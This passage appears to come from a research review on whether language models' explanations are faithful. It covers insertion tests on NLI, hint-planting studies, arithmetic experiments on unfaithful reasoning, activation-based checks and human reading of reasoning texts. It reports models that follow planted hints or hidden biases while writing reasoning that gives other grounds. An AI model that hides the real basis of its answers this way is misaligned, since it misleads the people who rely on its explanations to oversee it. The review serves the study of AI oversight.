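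These rates do not estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful, because the search tried many insertions per item and a longer search would have found more failures. The inserted word may also have made the model rely on another part of the input, in which case an explanation that names that part could be accurate. Atanasova and colleagues assume this is rare but did not test it.

A second test by the same team checks whether the reasons in an explanation lead to the same label. Many e-SNLI explanations follow a template such as "X is the same as Y", so a program can use X as a new premise and Y as a new hypothesis. For one neutral pair, the model's explanation was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But when given "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, the model labeled the pair "entailment". The program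 could build new pairs for 39% to 45% of the test items, and the model gave about a fifth of these a different label from the original.

### Mentioning the important words and leaving out the rest

An explanation that repeats the whole input always passes the insertion test, as Siegel and colleagues point out. They also object to counting only changes of label. A word that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% may count as important, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't. They therefore measure the size of the change by the total variation distance between the probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the insertion:

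TVD = ½ · Σ | P(label) − Q(label) |

They then calculate the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A correlation of 0 means that mentions carry no information about which words mattered. The table gives their e-SNLI results for Llama-2, a 2023 model family, prompted with 20 examples of human explanations.

| Model and order | Accuracy | Omission rate | Correlation |
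|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, label first | 57.7% | 32.5% | 0.245 |
| 7B, explanation first | 47.6% | 43.5% | 0.141 |
| 13B, label first | 67.1% | 39.4% | 0.227 |
| 13B, explanation first | 55.5% | 45.5% | 0.189 |
| 70B, label first | 85.5% | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| 70B, explanation first | 74.9% | 37.2% | 0.304 |

The largest model wrote the best explanations, though even its mentions were only moderately informative. Writing the explanation first made all three models less accurate and their explanations less faithful on both measures.

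On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the 70B model had a lower omission rate (24.1% when the label came first) but a correlation of only 0.083. Its explanations repeated so much of each question that they usually mentioned the inserted word whether or not it mattered.

In Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, the team replaced the probabilities with a simple record of whether the label changed, so that the test also works on models that give only text. The correlation then depends on three quantities:

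φ = √k · (T − F) / √[ (kT + F) · (k(1 − T) + 1 − F) ]

T is the share of label-changing words that the explanations mention, F is the share of harmless words they mention, and k is the number of label-changing words per harmless word. Suppose one model has T = 75% and F = 70%, and another has T = 60% and F = 10%. The first model has the lower omission rate (25% against 40%), but if both kinds of word are equally common (k = 1), its correlation is only 0.06, compared with 0.52 for the second.

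The correlation also depends on the choice of insertions. If only one inserted word in 21 changed the label, the second model's correlation would fall from 0.52 to 0.32, even though its explanations would be no worse. To avoid this, the team asks each model for explanations of different lengths, plots T against F, and measures the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that the mentions are uninformative, and 1 is a perfect score.

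They tested 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. All of their measures improved with task performance, and with size within each family of models. This suggests that newer models may do better. The largest models in the study date from 2024, so these rates do not describe the leading models of late 2026.

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tried to improve explanations without further training. They used the original insertion test on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After each model explained its label, they gave it the five input words with the highest attention scores and asked it to revise the explanation, for three rounds.

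| Model | Omission rate, first explanation | Omission rate, after three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 34.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.9% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.9% | 19.1% |

When the models chose the important words themselves, the rates after revision were nearly as low, at 22% to 38%. But the revised explanations were longer, and longer explanations mention more words of every kind. Wang and Atanasova do not report how often the revisions mentioned harmless words, so part of the improvement could come from length alone.

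### Would a person notice?

The insertion test checks only whether a word appears in the explanation, not whether the explanation gives a good reason. Three examples from the studies show how much the answers to these two questions can differ.

Siegel and colleagues gave Llama-2 70B a premise about "four joyous horses" and the hypothesis "The horses are scrawny." Inserting *joyous* moved the model towards "contradiction", and it explained, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The explanation passes the test, and it also exposes an unsound decision, because a person would immediately see that the reason is bad.

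In an example from Siegel and colleagues' later study, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed *building* to *greyish building*, it gave "entailment" 93.8%, a total variation distance of 0.94 between the two predictions. The model explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Most people would probably accept this reason, but the man was also sweeping the ground in the original version, which the model labelled "neutral". Adding *greyish* changed the model's answer, and the explanation doesn't mention it.

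The blue suit example is the opposite case. A black suit isn't blue, so "contradiction" is a defensible label, and the model may have chosen it for that reason. But its explanation, that a man is not a tall person, is false. Someone who judged the model by this explanation would reject a decision that may have been sound.

An explanation may mention the right word but leave out the shortcut. Inserting a word into the hypothesis that isn't in the premise reduces the overlap between the sentences, so a model with the overlap heuristic might stop answering "entailment" whatever the word means. If its explanation built a plausible argument around the new word, it would pass the insertion test without revealing that the model had only responded to the missing match. The insertion studies did not test whether models responded to the word's meaning or only to the missing match. Inserting the same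 word into both sentences would help, because it restores the match.

### Hints and shortcuts in reasoning texts

To test models that write out their reasoning before answering, researchers have planted hints in the prompt, much as others planted tokens in training data. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) describes the best-known example, a 2023 study by Turpin and co-authors. A prompt might say that a famous professor thinks the answer is option C. Models tended to follow such hints even when the hints were wrong, and to write reasoning that justified the answer on other grounds. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, as evidence that cues in the prompt can shape the reasoning. Neither the Turpin study nor the Anthropic paper used NLI.

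The same method can find biases that nobody planted. Siegel and colleagues describe a study that tested eight language models on pairs of prompts about hiring, loans and university admissions. The study found that gender, race, religion and the formality of the writing affected the models' decisions, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

A correct answer is weak evidence that the model's written reasoning is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports a mutual information of 0.057 between correctness and faithfulness, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the maximum for two yes-or-no properties).

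Wang and colleagues studied how unfaithful reasoning arises, using small networks that they trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each training example had three parts:

a × b − c → d − c → answer

The middle part is the reasoning step, and d should equal a × b. All calculations are modulo 97, so results start again from 0 after 96. The team replaced some numbers with random ones, at different rates in the first part and the reasoning step.

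A network can calculate the answer from the reasoning step or directly from the first part. With few errors in the training data, the networks learned to use the reasoning step. When 10% of the reasoning steps but only 1% of the first parts contained errors, the networks first used the step, which gave about 90% accuracy. Later in training they switched to calculating directly from the first part, and accuracy rose to about 99%. They still wrote the reasoning step, but the answer no longer depended on it. Training them to predict the answer accurately was enough to cause this, without any reward for misleading readers.

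The team then added a shortcut by ending each problem with a multiplication by c, as in (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, modulo 38. When c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is. When c is 2, the answer must be even, and when c is 19, it can only be 0 or 19. On problems with these three values, changing the reasoning step affected the networks' predictions less than on ordinary problems, and a wrong step more often came with a correct answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts make reasoning less faithful.

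The arithmetic itself could explain part of this difference. If a network always calculated the answer correctly from the d it had written, a random wrong d would still give the right answer about 50% of the time on the shortcut problems, compared with about 5% on all problems. A network could therefore seem not to use its written reasoning even when it always did. The results on errors in the training data are stronger evidence, because the modulus there is a prime number and such coincidences are rare.

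If something similar happened in NLI, a model with a reliable cue in the hypothesis could write a careful comparison of the sentences without that comparison affecting its label. Researchers could test for this by replacing a step in the comparison with a wrong one and checking whether the label changed. The arithmetic experiment makes this behavior plausible, but it can't show how often language models do it.

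### Comparing explanations with internal states

The insertion test can't show whether the model used the reasons in its explanation. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, look for those reasons in the network's internal activations. They extract the important concepts from an explanation, test whether each one is present in the activations or affects the answer, and score the explanation by the share of concepts that pass.

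One of their tasks uses questions that require two steps, such as naming the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The model should first identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer "Sweden". If its explanation names Bergman, the researchers check whether his name also appears in the model's activations at the positions where earlier work found such intermediate answers. They do this with Patchscopes, a method that turns activations into text.

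The largest model tested, Gemma-2-27B, answered only 22.3% of these questions correctly. When it did, its explanation named the right intermediate answer 77.8% of the time, but that answer appeared in the activations only 64.9% of the time. So in at least 12.9% of these cases, the explanation named the right intermediate answer with no sign of it in the activations. The model may have linked the film directly to Sweden, which would be a shortcut, or Patchscopes may have missed the name. Finding the name also doesn't prove that the model used it, because a network can represent information without relying on it.

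Bhan and colleagues used a more direct test on models that classified news articles and legal documents. They removed a concept from the activations and measured whether the probability of the predicted label changed. For correct predictions, explanations scored between 53% and 96%, depending on the model and dataset. Larger models did not always score higher. On news articles, the 9B version of Gemma-2 scored 96.0% and the 27B version 74.0%.

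Bhan and colleagues did not test NLI. Their method would suit an explanation that mentions a clear concept, such as negation. It would be harder to apply to the president and doctor pair, because the researchers would have to find out whether the activations represent who advised whom. An explanation could also mention both people and the advising without saying which of them gave the advice.

### How people read reasoning texts

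A person who judges a reasoning text also has to work out which parts of it mattered. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well people can do this. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, each wrote a reasoning text for each of 15 school mathematics problems, and both solved them all.

The researchers treated each sentence as a step. They removed one earlier step at a time, left the rest unchanged, and had the model write the next step again. If the meaning of that next step changed, they concluded that the removed step had influenced it. A language model judged whether the meaning had changed, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 200 sentences by hand.

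They made 50 multiple-choice questions from these results. Each question showed the text up to a target step and marked four earlier steps, exactly one of which had influenced the target. Participants also saw how the target would begin without that step. The 80 participants spoke English as their first language, had at least a bachelor's degree, and could earn a bonus for a good score. They spent a median of 44 seconds on each question.

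In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restates the problem, including the length of a sprint, and many readers would choose it. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model wrote something starting with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of the target step.

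Participants answered 29.0% of the questions correctly on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Education, a background in science or technology, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Participants did better on texts by DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on those by Qwen3-32B (20.9%).

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, far more agreement than chance would produce. But the shared answer was correct on only 10 of these 25 questions (40%). (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.) If the shared answers had been no better than guesses, 10 or more would still have been correct about 7% of the time. Levy and colleagues therefore have little evidence that the shared answers were better than guesses.

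Checks based on agreement can fail because several judges can share the same wrong account of a model. Adding judges or reporting a high kappa would not reveal the mistake, because agreement does not show that the account is correct. If people judged a model's reasoning text instead of a rationale from AREC, they might approve a process that they had largely constructed themselves.

The task was also narrower than understanding why a model gave its answer. Removing the sentence that restates the sprint problem may have had no effect because the same information was still in the prompt. Leave-one-out has the same weakness. A participant who chose that sentence could be right about which facts the model used and still get the question wrong. Participants also had to identify what influenced the next sentence, not the final answer, and removing a step might only change the order in which the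 model wrote things down.

The result also does not carry over directly to AREC's check. AREC's method had already selected the word pairs that affected the output, so its annotators had to decide whether those pairs were adequate for the label. That is a question about language, which people are much better placed to answer. And NLI explanations are often a single sentence, with fewer steps to connect than a mathematical reasoning text.

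A similar experiment on NLI would be easy to design. Participants could read a model's explanation for a HANS item and predict whether the model's label would change if the two people swapped roles or if a synonym replaced one of the verbs. Running the model on the changed sentences would show how often the participants were right.
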